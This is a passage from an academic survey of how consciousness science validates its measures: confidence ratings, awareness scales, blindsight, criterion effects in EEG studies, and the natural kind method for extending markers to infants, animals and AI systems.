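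Michel says we could conclude that 70% of this person's sensitivity came from conscious perception only if the person based their confidence on all of the conscious information and nothing else, and used that information perfectly. In practice, people forget what they saw and tend to overlook evidence against the answer they chose, so a low ratio could have many causes. Researchers therefore compare conditions in which the other causes should be about equal.

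The procedure also depends on the assumption that unconscious information doesn't raise confidence the way conscious information does. Vlassova and colleagues tested this in 2014 by having people judge which way a cloud of dots was moving. Beforehand, they showed other moving dots to one eye and hid them by showing brighter dots to the other eye. People could not tell whether the hidden dots were moving together or at random, so they were unconscious of this motion even by Eriksen's standard. When the hidden dots moved in the same direction as the cloud, people's judgements became more accurate, but their confidence did not change.

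### The Perceptual Awareness Scale

Other researchers prefer to have people rate the experience itself. Thomas Ramsøy and Morten Overgaard developed the Perceptual Awareness Scale in 2004 by showing people simple coloured shapes very briefly and letting them make up their own categories for how clear the experience was. Nearly everyone arrived at four: no experience, a brief glimpse, an almost clear image and a clear image. Ramsøy and Overgaard hoped people would use their own categories more accurately than ones experimenters gave them.

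The awareness scale and confidence ratings give different results. In a 2010 study by Kristian Sandberg and colleagues, people who chose the lowest awareness rating identified the stimulus correctly 27.9% of the time, just above chance. People who chose the lowest confidence rating were right 36.6% of the time. Perhaps the awareness scale picks up weak experiences that people would otherwise dismiss as guesses. Michel suggests another explanation. Someone who saw a flicker but not its shape can honestly report both "a brief glimpse" and "a guess", because the first answer is about whether they saw anything and the second is about whether they saw the shape. If so, the awareness scale could lead researchers to conclude that people consciously saw a shape when they saw only a flicker.

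In *The Mismeasure of Consciousness*, Michel makes a more basic objection, a version of the coordination problem. Researchers use the scale to measure how conscious people are of a stimulus, but people rate how clear it looks, which may be a different thing. Someone looking at a harbour in fog sees only vague shapes, but may be as fully conscious of them as of sharp shapes on a clear day. Ratings do rise with performance, but this doesn't show that the scale measures consciousness, because clearer images are easier to identify whether or not people are more conscious of them.

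The objection affects how researchers interpret brain recordings. Two electrical signals are the main candidates for a correlate of visual consciousness. One peaks towards the back of the brain about 200 milliseconds after the stimulus, and the other peaks in frontal areas at about 300 milliseconds. Andersen and colleagues found that they could predict people's ratings on the scale from activity at the back of the brain in the earlier period, but not from frontal activity in the later one. They concluded that the earlier activity was the more likely correlate, which fits recurrent processing theory. Michel replies that the earlier activity might determine how clear the image is, while the later activity might determine whether it becomes conscious, which would fit global workspace theory.

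Michel's argument is most convincing against treating the upper steps of the scale as degrees of consciousness. It is less convincing against the line between "no experience" and the other steps, since a vague experience is still an experience. But people have to decide for themselves how faint an impression must be to count as "no experience", so their criterion matters most at that line.

### The argument that nobody can check a report

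Sceptics think that these problems have no solution. Michel combines several of their arguments into a general case, which goes roughly as follows:

1. To check a procedure by comparison, researchers need another valid way of detecting the same thing.
2. Reports are the only valid way of detecting consciousness.
3. So researchers cannot check reports by comparison.
4. The only alternative is to model how reports come about and work out what errors this would cause.
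5. Introspection is too complicated to model.
6. So researchers cannot check reports at all.

Alvin Goldman argued in 2002 that a correlate of reports can validate them only if it is itself an accurate measure of consciousness, and that nobody could establish its accuracy without relying on reports. Elizabeth Irvine adds that without an independent point of reference, researchers can't show even an extreme bias in reporting to be a mistake. According to Spener, Irvine recommends giving up report-based measures altogether.

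Spener herself is less sweeping, but she explains why bias is harder to remove from reports than from measurements of sensitivity. An experimenter measuring someone's *d*′ has a record of when the flashes occurred, so they can count the hits and false alarms. They have no such record of when the person had an experience. Spener thinks researchers could still make it less plausible that a given set of reports is biased, but only if they understood how people access their own experiences. She finds no supporters of confidence ratings who have worked out an account of this.

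For the fifth step, Michel cites Schwitzgebel, who described introspection as "a cognitive confluence of crazy spaghetti". Irvine lists memory, association and people's tendency to shape their own experiences among the possible influences, and expects them to vary between people and between tasks. But she says only that sorting them out would "take a while", not that it would be impossible.

### Two fallible principles

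Michel rejects the first step. He argues that a comparison can be informative even if the other procedure is known to be inaccurate, as when people used their unreliable sense of touch to check the first thermoscopes. He proposes two principles to play a similar role for consciousness:

- The better someone sees something, the more likely they are to be conscious of it.
- People can usually tell whether they are conscious of something.

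The first principle makes performance relevant. If a large, clear picture of a squirrel appears on a screen every five seconds and people press a button whenever they see it, their performance is a better guide to whether they are conscious of the squirrel than how often they blink. If a method of collecting reports gave results unrelated to performance even in cases this easy, researchers would have good reason to distrust it.

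The second principle limits how far researchers should trust performance. Some people with brain damage do well on visual tasks but sincerely say that they see nothing. If people can usually tell whether they see something, then performance is probably misleading in these cases. Michel concludes that a report-based method would be better than performance alone if it agreed with performance in ordinary cases and allowed for exceptions like these. This answers Irvine's further complaint that collecting reports is pointless if researchers believe them only when they match other evidence. Michel claims only that this kind of calibration is possible and under way.

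This is a good reply to Goldman, whose standard would also have ruled out the thermoscope. But the analogy with temperature has an important weakness. People corrected touch using the principle of single value, which is meant to hold without exception, while Michel's principles are only supposed to hold most of the time. When someone performs well and denies seeing anything, this could be an exception to either principle, and we can't tell which from the principles alone.

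### Modelling the errors

Michel also rejects the fifth step. Physicists calibrate atomic clocks partly by modelling how magnetic fields and collisions between atoms affect the reading, and he thinks researchers can do something similar with reports. They don't need a complete model of introspection, because random errors, such as pressing the wrong button, tend to cancel out over many trials. Differences between people can also cancel out if some are too cautious and others are not cautious enough.

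The remaining errors push most people in the same direction. For example, people often try to keep their false alarms below some level, which makes them more cautious as the stimulus gets fainter. Adding participants won't remove this error, but researchers can model it because it is systematic.

Stephen Fleming and Raymond Dolan did this in 2010 for a method in which people bet on their answers. Participants saw a masked string of letters, decided whether it was a word, and then bet £5 or 50p that they were right. Bets have some advantages over ratings, since people care about money and don't have to interpret the categories on a scale. But people who especially dislike losing money might bet low even when they are fairly sure.

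Fleming and Dolan calculated how an ideal bettor would behave at each level of performance on the word task, and how the bets would change if losses mattered more than gains. The model in which losses mattered more predicted fewer high bets, especially when the stakes were large. The participants behaved much as it predicted, and Fleming and Dolan could estimate how strongly the dislike of losses affected each person. Other researchers then developed versions of the task in which people could not lose money.

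Michel adds that a method only has to be accurate enough for its purpose. If researchers want to know whether magnetic stimulation of the prefrontal cortex makes people less conscious of a stimulus, they can compare reports with and without the stimulation. An error that affects both sets of reports equally won't change the conclusion.

The betting study shows that introspection is simple enough to model usefully in at least some cases. But it doesn't fully answer Goldman, because the model describes how people should bet given the information in their visual system, not which of that information was conscious. To infer consciousness from bets, researchers still have to assume that people can't bet well on what they perceive unconsciously.

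### Blindsight

Blindsight is the main test of these ideas. It occurs in some people with damage to the primary visual cortex, who can often identify things in the affected part of their visual field that they say they don't see. Many researchers regard this as the clearest case of perception without consciousness.

Phillips, in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, thinks this is a mistake because patients have weak and abnormal visual experiences and are cautious about reporting them. Signal detection theory shows how this could work. Suppose a patient has a *d*′ of 1 and has to say which of two moments contained a flash. They will be right about 76% of the time. If they say "seen" only when the sensory activity is at least 2.5 standard deviations above the average for no flash, they will report just 7% of the flashes. This looks like good performance with almost no awareness,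 but the patient may have experienced many of the flashes they did not report.

How researchers collect reports also affects the results. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) investigated whether a patient, GR, had unconscious vision or severely degraded conscious vision. Overgaard has since cited this study among those in which apparently unconscious effects disappear when people use the Perceptual Awareness Scale. A patient limited to "seen" and "not seen" may choose "not seen" for what they would otherwise call a brief glimpse.

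Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, accept that Phillips can explain some of the studies and that some patients have some awareness of some stimuli. They argue that in other cases awareness is clearly worse than the patient's visual sensitivity would suggest. They also question whether a change in criterion always leaves experience the same.

Some of the evidence comes from bets that another patient, GY, made on his own answers. In 2011 Persaud and colleagues adjusted the stimuli so that GY performed equally well in the normal and the damaged parts of his visual field. He bet high in both, but in the damaged part his high bets were less likely to be on correct answers. Caution alone does not explain this well, because a cautious person makes fewer high bets but should still make them on the answers they have most reason to trust. Phillips could reply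 that GY's remaining experiences are so unlike normal vision that he doesn't know how far to rely on them.

The betting results therefore count against the simplest version of Phillips's view, that blindsight is ordinary faint vision plus caution, but they don't rule out a strange and degraded kind of conscious vision. Michel's second principle doesn't settle the matter either, because Phillips can accept that people can usually tell what they experience but say that these patients are an exception. The dispute has wider consequences because, as Schwitzgebel notes in *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?*, researchers also rely on blindsight to argue that consciousness is not the same thing as signal strength.

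### What happens when people become more cautious

Criterion effects also matter in experiments on healthy people. Researchers often record brain activity, sort the trials into "seen" and "unseen" based on participants' reports, and treat the two groups as conscious and unconscious perception. A participant's caution may make the "seen" group more trustworthy, but it also affects the "unseen" group.

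The earlier example with a *d*′ of 2 illustrates this. Let the average activity without a flash be 0, so that the average with a flash is 2. The table shows what happens to trials that contain a flash when the criterion moves from 1 to 2:

| Criterion | Flashes reported | Average activity, "seen" | Average activity, "unseen" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 50% | 2.8 | 1.2 |

Both averages rise, although the flashes and the brain's responses to them are the same, because the trials that move from "seen" to "unseen" are the weakest of the "seen" trials but stronger than all the "unseen" ones. A researcher who looked only at the "unseen" trials would find more activity when people were cautious and might conclude that the brain processes more information unconsciously.

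*Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness* (Fahrenfort, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that tested for this effect using EEG, which records electrical activity from the scalp. Participants watched a rapid stream of line patterns, and on three quarters of trials one pattern contained a square made of lines at a different angle.

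In the first experiment, 16 people pressed a button when they saw the square. In some blocks, they heard an unpleasant tone and expected to lose three cents whenever they missed a square. In other blocks, the tone followed false alarms, which cost ten cents each. In the second experiment, 26 people used the Perceptual Awareness Scale, and any rating above "no experience" counted as "seen". They were told to report what they experienced regardless of the feedback.

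The incentives had a large effect on the criterion and a much smaller one on sensitivity. The criterion here is a number that is 0 when people show no bias, negative when they lean towards "seen" and positive when they lean towards "unseen":

| | Criterion, misses punished | Criterion, false alarms punished | *d*′, misses punished | *d*′, false alarms punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button press | −0.30 | 0.73 | 2.12 | 2.39 |
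| Awareness scale | −0.59 | 0.60 | 1.29 | 1.59 |

Fahrenfort and colleagues then trained a computer program to tell from the EEG whether a square had been present. They sorted the trials by report and tested the program at three moments when it had generally done best. It did better on trials from the cautious condition at 266 and 430 milliseconds, but not at 137. This advantage disappeared when they left the trials unsorted, so the incentives had not simply made the brain's responses to the squares easier to detect.

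In the first experiment, the effect appeared only in the "unseen" trials, and in the second it appeared mainly in the "seen" ones. Simulations suggest that this happened because people were more sensitive to the squares in the first experiment. If so, two laboratories could reach different conclusions about unconscious processing simply because one used slightly easier stimuli.

Sandberg and Overgaard, in *Comment on ‘Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures’*, reply that researchers already knew that context affects reports, and that nobody should treat a rating of "no experience" as proof that there was none. They also think the manipulation was too extreme. If experimenters punished people for giving extraverted answers on a personality test, the scores would change, but this would show only that punishment changes answers. Participants also read instructions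 to choose the lowest rating only if they were "100% convinced" that there was no square, which Sandberg and Overgaard say encourages them to report confidence rather than experience. They add that many studies only need to show that clearer and less clear experiences differ in the brain, and that caution alone is unlikely to create such a difference.

Fahrenfort and colleagues, in *Response to comment on ‘Criterion placement threatens the construct validity’*, answer that their feedback was always truthful, unlike the false feedback in an earlier study that Sandberg and Overgaard cite. They add that people's criteria also shift without punishment, for example when targets become more common. Their main finding was about how such shifts affect brain measures, which the earlier work had not tested. They also don't see how acknowledging the problem would solve it.

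Sandberg and Overgaard are right that the experiments don't show how large the effect is in ordinary use of the scale. But they accept that the effect exists, and their reply does little to defend studies that rely on "unseen" trials to show how much the brain can do unconsciously. The conclusion also depends on whether the incentives changed what people experienced or only what they said. About two thirds of the consciousness researchers who answered a survey thought that such shifts don't involve changes in experience. Michel and Lau's doubt about criterion effects applies here too, although a three-cent fine seems unlikely to change what someone sees.

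One way to avoid the problem is to have people compare two experiences instead of judging one against a private standard. In a 2015 study by Megan Peters and Hakwan Lau, participants saw two masked displays, only one of which contained stripes. They guessed the tilt of the stripes in both, then bet on the guess they thought more likely to be right. Even someone cautious about saying "seen" had to choose one. Phillips reports that people could bet better than chance as soon as they could identify the tilt better than chance, so there was no sign of perception without awareness. Fahrenfort and colleagues doubt that this solves the problem with reports, because betting on one of two displays looks much like another task with a right answer. Peters and Lau may have removed the private standard only by going back to measuring performance.

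## Extending measurement to infants, animals and machines

Bets and ratings require a participant who understands the instructions, so they cannot be used with a newborn or a fish. The theory-first strategy would postpone such cases until one theory has been accepted, and Mckilliam (2024), in *Natural kind reasoning in consciousness science*, suggests that this may be the wrong order. Mckilliam and several others recommend a version of the measurement-first strategy that has worked in medicine and biology as well as in thermometry.

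### From symptoms to a common cause

*Consciousness, Concepts and Natural Kinds*, by Bayne and Shea, describes how the diagnosis of hepatitis changed. Doctors once diagnosed it from jaundice, fever, the patient's history and an abdominal examination. Investigators then noticed that some cases came in outbreaks that suggested infection through faeces, while others took longer to develop and had no obvious chain of transmission. They later connected this second group with blood transfusions. When they looked for causes that would explain the grouping, they found several different viruses. Doctors now test for these viruses, and a test result can take precedence over the symptoms that led to the viruses' discovery.

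Nicholas Shea and Tim Bayne proposed in 2010 that researchers could study consciousness in the same way. This is the natural kind method. A natural kind is a grouping found in nature whose members share many properties because of a common underlying cause. The method has five steps:

1. Start with cases where hardly anyone doubts the report, such as a healthy adult who clearly sees a picture, or who sees nothing because the picture was too brief.
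2. Look for markers, meaning abilities or brain measures that are present when people report the experience and absent when they don't.
3. Check whether the markers also predict one another. If they do, infer that they probably have a common cause.
4. Use the whole cluster of markers to judge individuals who cannot report, and to find reports that are probably mistaken.
5. Revise the list of markers in the light of the results, and repeat.

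In *Methodological Encounters with the Phenomenal Kind*, Shea (2012) gives the study of sleep as a precedent for step 3. Heart rate, breathing, eye movements and what people say when they wake up form several clusters, each with its own pattern of brain activity. Researchers have good evidence that REM sleep is a natural kind, although they have not fully worked out its mechanism.

Bayne and Shea prefer this method to two simpler ones. Researchers could collect whatever correlates with reports, but then they could never use a correlate to show that a report was wrong. Or they could replace consciousness with something easier to measure. Stanislas Dehaene, Hakwan Lau and Sid Kouider did this in 2017, when they divided consciousness into the global availability of information and the brain's monitoring of itself. Bayne and Shea object that this may only replace consciousness with a different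 topic, unless someone shows that the two together account for everything people meant by "consciousness".

The natural kind method requires a natural kind at or near consciousness, and Bayne and Shea regard it as an open question whether there is one. The method does not assume that consciousness is physical. It would also work if consciousness were a non-physical property that always accompanied a certain brain process.

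Researchers already have some candidate markers of consciousness. In one task, people briefly see a word such as "frigid" and then have to complete the letters "fri" to make any other word. People who consciously saw "frigid" can avoid it and answer "fright". If a mask stops people from consciously seeing the word, they tend to answer "frigid", because it still influences them, an effect psychologists call priming.

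Another candidate comes from training people to blink at a tone by following it with a puff of air to the eye. If the puff comes while the tone is still playing, people learn whether or not they can report the connection, but if it comes shortly after the tone stops, they seem to learn only if they can report it. Consciousness also seems to help people notice quickly that a rule they have learned no longer holds.

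Avoiding a word and blinking at a tone have no obvious reason to depend on the same thing, so if they did appear and disappear together, a common cause would be a good explanation. Shea explains how to look for such clusters but does not claim to have found one. Some of the evidence also conflicts, as Scott and colleagues reported in 2018 that people can learn new associations between stimuli in different senses without being conscious of them. Michel has since also objected that such markers may track strong signals rather than consciousness.

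### An imaginary fish

In *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, Mckilliam imagines researchers finding that fish can override primed responses and quickly unlearn a rule. This would be only modest evidence that fish process information in the way that gives rise to experience in us, because they might do both by some means of their own. Mckilliam thinks the evidence would be compelling if masking the stimulus abolished both abilities, as it does in people. The abilities would then seem to depend on one process that masking interrupts.

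"Compelling" seems too strong because of what Browning and Veit (2020), in *The measurement problem of consciousness*, call the indicator validity problem. Researchers find markers by comparing conscious and unconscious processing in humans, then use them to distinguish conscious organisms from non-conscious ones. But a person who fails to see a masked word is still conscious, and is probably having many other experiences at the time. The word task therefore shows what changes when one more thing enters an ongoing experience, not what an animal needs in order to have any experience at all. A fish could have the process that makes the difference in the word task while lacking something that every human participant had throughout.

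The fish result would still be useful. It would show that humans are not the only animals with this combination of abilities, and it would make it harder to argue that the combination makes people conscious but not fish. Browning and Veit do not think people should wait for certainty before protecting animals, and they recommend a precautionary principle.

### Using markers to correct reports

Shea uses genetics to argue that a marker could be more trustworthy than a report, even though researchers find the markers by trusting reports. Shea calls the opposite view the "beguiling thought". Biologists first identified genes by the patterns of inheritance that Gregor Mendel had described. They then discovered that DNA was responsible for these patterns, and can now identify genes as stretches of DNA even where inheritance does not follow Mendel's patterns.

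Some invented figures show why this is consistent. Suppose researchers run 1,000 trials, and the truth about them is as follows:

| | Marker present | Marker absent |
|---|---|---|
| Experience reported | 480 trials, all conscious | 20 trials, 5 conscious |
| No experience reported | 20 trials, 15 conscious | 480 trials, none conscious |

The reports are right in 97% of the trials, which is easily accurate enough to discover the marker. But in the 40 trials where the report and the marker disagree, the marker is right 30 times. So someone can think reports are generally excellent evidence and still believe the marker when the two conflict. Shea adds that researchers may be only moderately sure of any single report but very sure that most reports in a large sample are correct, and that this may be enough to find a test that is more accurate than reports in individual cases.

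In practice nobody can look up the figures in such a table, so researchers need some other reason to accept the marker's result, such as several more markers giving the same result.

The table also assumes that people were conscious in very few of the trials where they reported nothing. If the absent-minded driver does experience the road, and experiences like hers are common, then many of the trials classed as unconscious would be conscious. Whatever all experiences have in common would appear on both sides of the comparison, so researchers would discard it and keep the markers of being able to report. Shea accepts that the method can work with some misclassified cases but not too many. The method is therefore least secure on whether people experience more than they can report, which is one of the questions it was meant to answer.

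### A person who may be wrong about their own imagery

Mckilliam's *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science* applies the method to mental imagery. Most people say picturing their house is something like seeing it faintly. People with aphantasia say they have no visual experience when they try. For a long time nobody could tell whether the two groups had different experiences or only described similar experiences differently. Such disagreements contributed to the collapse of introspective psychology about a century ago.

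Physiological evidence now suggests that people with aphantasia, who report no mental imagery, do experience imagining differently from other people. Someone shown red lines in one eye and green lines in the other sees the two alternately rather than as a mixture. Imagining a green pattern beforehand makes most people more likely to see green first. Rebecca Keogh and Joel Pearson found in 2018 that this effect was almost absent in people with aphantasia. People with aphantasia also have a weaker fear response to frightening stories, measured by how well their skin conducts electricity, although frightening pictures affect them normally. Their pupils respond normally to real light but, unlike most people's, don't respond to the brightness of things they try to imagine.

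Suppose someone reports vivid imagery but shows none of these effects. Mckilliam considers three explanations. The first is that the effects are unrelated to conscious imagery, but then their match with reports of imagery in everyone else would be a strange coincidence. The second is that the experiments went wrong, which researchers can check. If they find no fault, the remaining explanation is that the person is mistaken about their own experience.

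A version of the old bucket demonstration supports this reasoning. Reports of experience rarely contradict each other as directly as the two hands did, because two people's experiences may really differ. Mckilliam therefore imagines one hand testing two buckets. The second feels much warmer, but a thermometer gives the same reading in both. The sensations don't contradict each other, because the buckets could differ in temperature. Still, thermometers and hands usually agree, and if nobody can find anything wrong with the thermometer, the hand is more likely to be at fault.

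How far this justifies overruling a person's report depends on how reliably the effects appear in individuals, and the studies mostly compare groups. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 people who report imagery are mistaken, and that each of the three effects appears in 80% of people who do have imagery, independently of the others. About eight people with real imagery would then show none of the effects. If the ten who are mistaken also show none, a person without any of the effects has a slightly better than even chance of being wrong about their imagery. If each effect appeared in only 60% of people with imagery, that chance would fall to about one in seven. Mckilliam's argument is sound in principle, but researchers would need figures like these before applying it to an individual.

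A harder case is someone who denies having any imagery but shows all three effects. They could be mistaken, or they could have unconscious imagery. Some evidence for unconscious imagery is that telling people not to imagine a red apple also affects which colour they see first. Mckilliam proposes looking for a group of people whose brains and behaviour differ both from those of people with ordinary imagery and from those of people with none. If a thorough search found no such group, the best explanation would be that the person was mistaken. If it found one, researchers would still have to work out whether this person belonged to it.

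The evidence is mixed. People usually take longer to judge whether two shapes match if they have to rotate one of them further in their minds. Pounder and colleagues found in 2022 that this was also true of people who reported little or no imagery. These people may use another strategy, or the task may not need conscious imagery.

### Working outwards from adult humans

In a 2022 paper on invertebrates, Jonathan Birch called methods of this kind "theory-light". *Consciousness at sea* (Mikhalevich, 2025) explains that he was trying to avoid two other approaches. A "theory-heavy" approach starts from a full theory, which can settle the question before anyone studies the animal. A theory that requires language or a mammalian cortex excludes the octopus by definition, while integrated information theory may include it just as quickly. A "theory-neutral" approach picks markers without any theory,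 which leaves little reason to think they indicate consciousness. Birch instead relies on limited hypotheses about which abilities and brain features are connected with experience, and treats the list as open to revision.

Davoody Beni (2026), in *The flawed logic of theory-free natural kind reasoning*, objects that inferring the best explanation of a cluster conflicts with the aim of neutrality between theories. This is a fair criticism of anyone who claims to use no theory, but a weaker one of Birch's theory-light approach. Regnault also had to assume that one body of water has one temperature, and he could rely on this assumption because his opponents accepted it. Theory-light researchers need assumptions that supporters of rival theories can share, which is a more realistic aim than complete neutrality.

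In *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond*, Bayne, Seth and colleagues explain how to extend tests from one population to the next. Researchers first find out which tests agree with each other in adults who can report their experiences. They then try the tests on a neighbouring group, such as sleeping adults, brain-injured patients or infants. They start with the confidence in each test that they gained from the adult work, and revise it according to whether the tests still agree. A test that no longer agrees with the others loses credibility, even as a test for adults. A new test that researchers could not use on healthy adults can gain some credibility if it agrees with the rest. The revised confidence levels become the starting point for the next group.

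The tests will sometimes conflict. Suppose an unresponsive patient's brain activity shows that they are imagining playing tennis when asked to, but not that they are following the plot of a film. Either the first result is a false alarm or the second is a miss. Bayne and colleagues recommend weighing how reliable each test is. For example, suppose 30% of conscious patients pass the tennis test but only 2% of unconscious ones do, and suppose 50% of conscious patients pass the film test and 10% of unconscious ones do. If the patient was equally likely to be conscious or unconscious beforehand, the odds that they are conscious become

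(0.30/0.02) × (0.50/0.90) ≈ 8.3 to 1,

or about 89%, provided the two tests tend to go wrong independently. The failed test counts for little, because many conscious patients fail it.

The same calculation shows why confidence should fall as cases become less like adult humans. The answer depends heavily on the 2%, the proportion of unconscious patients who pass the tennis test. Researchers have some basis for estimating this in people, but in a very different animal they may not know whether unconscious individuals would pass a comparable test 2% or 30% of the time. With 30%, the probability in the example falls from 89% to about 36%. An unfamiliar animal might also have evolved its own way of doing the task, and people's ordinary judgements about whether it is conscious become a less reliable check. *How to discover the natural kind of consciousness under population shifts* similarly argues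 that the assumptions that justify generalising among humans do not automatically extend beyond them.

It is not always clear which cases are closest to us. Newborns are closer than adult octopuses in ancestry, but octopuses may be closer in some cognitive abilities. Judging closeness by brain structure has misled researchers before. Mikhalevich recounts that they long thought birds' brains were too small and too unlike mammals' to support sophisticated thinking. The behaviour of crows and parrots and new work on brain evolution changed their minds, and they came to regard one region of the bird brain as the counterpart of the mammalian prefrontal cortex. Their mistake was about intelligence, but researchers could make the same one about consciousness.

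Bayne and Shea are fairly optimistic about extending measurements of consciousness to infants. They think infants are unlikely to have their own form of consciousness, because development would then have to replace it with the adult form. Infants don't show every feature of adult pain, but someone who knew what caused those features to cluster could look for that cause in infants.

Consciousness is harder to measure in other animals, because a marker may be specific to humans or mammals. For example, a characteristic signal between a mammal's thalamus and cortex would be a useless marker in an octopus, whose nervous system has a different structure. But if researchers knew what that signal did, they could look for something that did the same job in the octopus. Similarly, someone who knew nitrogen only from everyday conditions might think it had to be a gas, but chemists who understand why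 it is a gas also know that it becomes liquid when cold enough. Bayne and Shea admit that the method might never reveal what such a signal does.

Animals arguably should not be left until last. Bayne and colleagues compare studying consciousness only in humans to studying the chemical elements only through copper, but they still recommend moving on first to difficult human cases, such as infants and brain-injured patients. *To test the boundaries of consciousness, study animals* (Brown, Paul and Birch) questions this starting point. In *Animals and the iterative natural kind strategy*, Bayne, Seth and colleagues (2024) reply that they are not sure how much the two groups disagree. Many animals can perform learning tasks that an unresponsive patient cannot, which would make it easier to see whether the behavioural markers still occur together.

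### Machines

A machine may pass a behavioural test by imitating people. Following commands is good evidence of consciousness in a brain-injured patient, but very weak evidence in a computer program designed to follow them. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues therefore proposed in 2025 examining how an AI system works inside. They listed indicators drawn from several theories, including global workspace theory, higher-order theories and recurrent processing theory. Each indicator a system has affects the probability that it is conscious. They assume, as a working hypothesis, that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness.

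In *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness*, Florentin Koch (2026) regards this as an improvement on behavioural tests but sees two problems with the probabilities. To use an indicator, researchers multiply the prior odds that a machine is conscious by the indicator's likelihood ratio, which is its frequency in conscious machines divided by its frequency in unconscious ones. A ratio of 10 would raise a prior probability of 10% to about 53%.

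The first problem is calibration. People can check a weather forecaster by seeing whether it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Nobody can check estimates of machine consciousness this way, because no machines are already known to be conscious or unconscious. The ratio of 10 is therefore a judgement that nobody can test. Koch makes the same criticism of the Digital Consciousness Model, which combines experts' views about which indicators a system has with assumptions drawn from various theories. Its results may follow correctly from these inputs, but nobody can compare them with known outcomes.

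The second problem is whether an indicator transfers to machines. Even if an indicator worked perfectly in adults, infants, patients and animals, researchers would still need a reason to think it meant the same thing in a computer. It should carry over if consciousness depends only on how information processing is organised and the machine has the same organisation. But researchers would have to establish both claims, and data from living things cannot establish the first. Bayne and Shea accept that if the cause of the cluster turned out to be something only living things have, the natural kind method would not by itself settle whether a machine could be conscious.

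Koch suggests testing, piece by piece, the assumptions behind extending measures of consciousness to new systems. Researchers could compare ordinary brains with brain tissue grown in a dish, living neurons connected to computers, chips modelled on neurons and conventional digital systems. If a set of indicators stopped occurring together when the material changed, that would count against relying on them in machines. If they still occurred together, that would remove one objection but would not show that the machines were conscious.

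These problems also affect work on animals, since nobody has independently confirmed which fish, if any, are conscious. But fish share ancestors, neurons and much of their body chemistry with us, so there is some reason to expect a marker linked to experience in humans to be linked to it in fish too. Conventional computers lack these similarities, so whether an indicator is evidence of consciousness in them depends almost entirely on whether the theory behind it is right.

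### When there is more than one thing to find

The biggest difficulty for the natural kind method arises before researchers apply it beyond humans. Phillips argued in 2018 that researchers disagree about which initial evidence to trust, and that their choice could affect how many clusters they find. A simple curve illustrates this possibility in Mckilliam's comparison with Newton's method.

The curve *y* = *x*² − 4 crosses the horizontal axis at 2 and at −2. For this curve, Newton's method turns a guess *x* into the next guess by the rule

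next guess = (*x* + 4/*x*)/2.

Starting at 1 gives 2.5, then 2.05, then 2.0006, approaching 2. Starting at −1 gives the same numbers with minus signs, which approach −2. Both sequences converge equally quickly, and neither contains any sign of the other answer. Groups that start from reports and groups that start from performance could likewise settle on different answers, with no sign in their own results that another answer exists.

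Bayne and Shea reply that researchers agree about more than Phillips suggests, since nearly all accept verbal reports, deliberate actions and lasting memories as evidence of consciousness. Groups using the method also keep adding markers, so those that begin with different lists may end up with much the same one. Bayne and Shea describe a natural kind as "a sort of attractor". They grant that convergence is not guaranteed, but think the only way to find out is to try. They see further evidence of similar starting points in the fact that researchers from different traditions go to the same conferences and publish in the same journals. In *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, Mckilliam reports a reviewer's worry that sharing conferences and journals might lead people to agree whether or not they are right.

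On the curve, starting points as far apart as 100 and 0.1 both lead to 2, while 0.1 and −0.1 lead to different answers despite being close together. General agreement is therefore not enough if the remaining disagreement falls across a dividing line. The dispute over blindsight suggests that it might, because the two sides disagree about which to believe when reports and performance conflict.

In Shea's version of the method, researchers look for every cluster in the data and count them, instead of following one sequence of guesses. If there is only one, this is good evidence that experience and cognitive access always occur together. If there are two, one set of markers might depend on local loops in the cortex and the other on broadcasting information across the brain. The loops would usually trigger the broadcasting, so both sets would normally appear together, but in unusual cases one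 would appear without the other.

Shea rejects the idea that the first process could stay permanently hidden behind the second, using an analogy with the comedians Penn and Teller. Suppose one of them never speaks. Someone with their eyes shut might learn only from the other that he is there, but could then reach out and touch him. Similarly, if the local loops are a separate process, they should have some effects of their own.

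If researchers found two clusters, they would still have to work out which one is experience. The local loops might be conscious by themselves, or they might be an unconscious stage that normally comes just before experience. Shea discusses further evidence that could help to decide, but the comparison with hepatitis is less encouraging here. When investigators found several viruses, they could say that there were several diseases without deciding which was the real hepatitis. Researchers could also give separate names to two processes linked to consciousness, but if a fish had only one of them, they would still not know whether the fish had any experience.

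### Ruling processes out

Researchers may be able to make progress by agreeing on some of the things consciousness is not, without first deciding what it is. Paßler (2023) proposes this in *The exclusionary approach to consciousness* as a backup in case attempts to validate a measure of consciousness fail.

The usual comparison of "seen" and "unseen" trials needs stimuli near the limit of visibility, where reports are least reliable, and it also picks up processes other than conscious experience. In one study, certain fast brain waves predicted whether people would see a stimulus up to 50 milliseconds before it appeared. These waves could not have been part of experiencing the stimulus, and probably just made the brain more responsive. According to a review that Paßler cites, 412 experiments published between 2001 and 2019 located correlates of consciousness in almost every part of the cortex.

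Paßler's approach reverses the comparison by keeping the experience the same and changing something else. Experimenters might, for instance, show people the same large, clear picture in two conditions but ask them to press a button in only one. If people's experience of the picture stays the same while some of the brain activity changes, that activity is probably not part of what produces the experience, and any theory that identified consciousness with it would have to change. The method requires only that people can tell whether two vivid experiences are alike under normal conditions, which even many sceptics about reports accept.

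Ruling out a brain process as the basis of an experience is easier than identifying the process responsible, and Paßler intends the approach to add to the usual search rather than replace it. But the reasoning also assumes that the same experience always depends on the same kind of brain activity. If either of two processes could produce an experience, it might stay the same while the brain switched from one to the other, and researchers would wrongly exclude both. They might also miss a small change in the experience, although this is less likely with a vivid picture than with a faint one.

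Excluding a brain process as a basis of consciousness can weaken some reasons for thinking that an infant or a fish is not conscious, but it cannot show that either is conscious. For example, if experiments on adults showed that a certain kind of frontal activity was involved in preparing a report and not in the experience itself, a newborn's lack of that activity would no longer be a reason to doubt that the newborn feels pain.

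## Whether markers track consciousness or only strong signals

The markers that researchers would look for in a fish mostly come from experiments on people. If people can do a task with conscious stimuli but not with unconscious ones, researchers infer that the task requires consciousness. Matthias Michel argues in *Consciousness doesn't do that* (2026) that most of these experiments show only that people do badly when they can barely perceive the stimulus.

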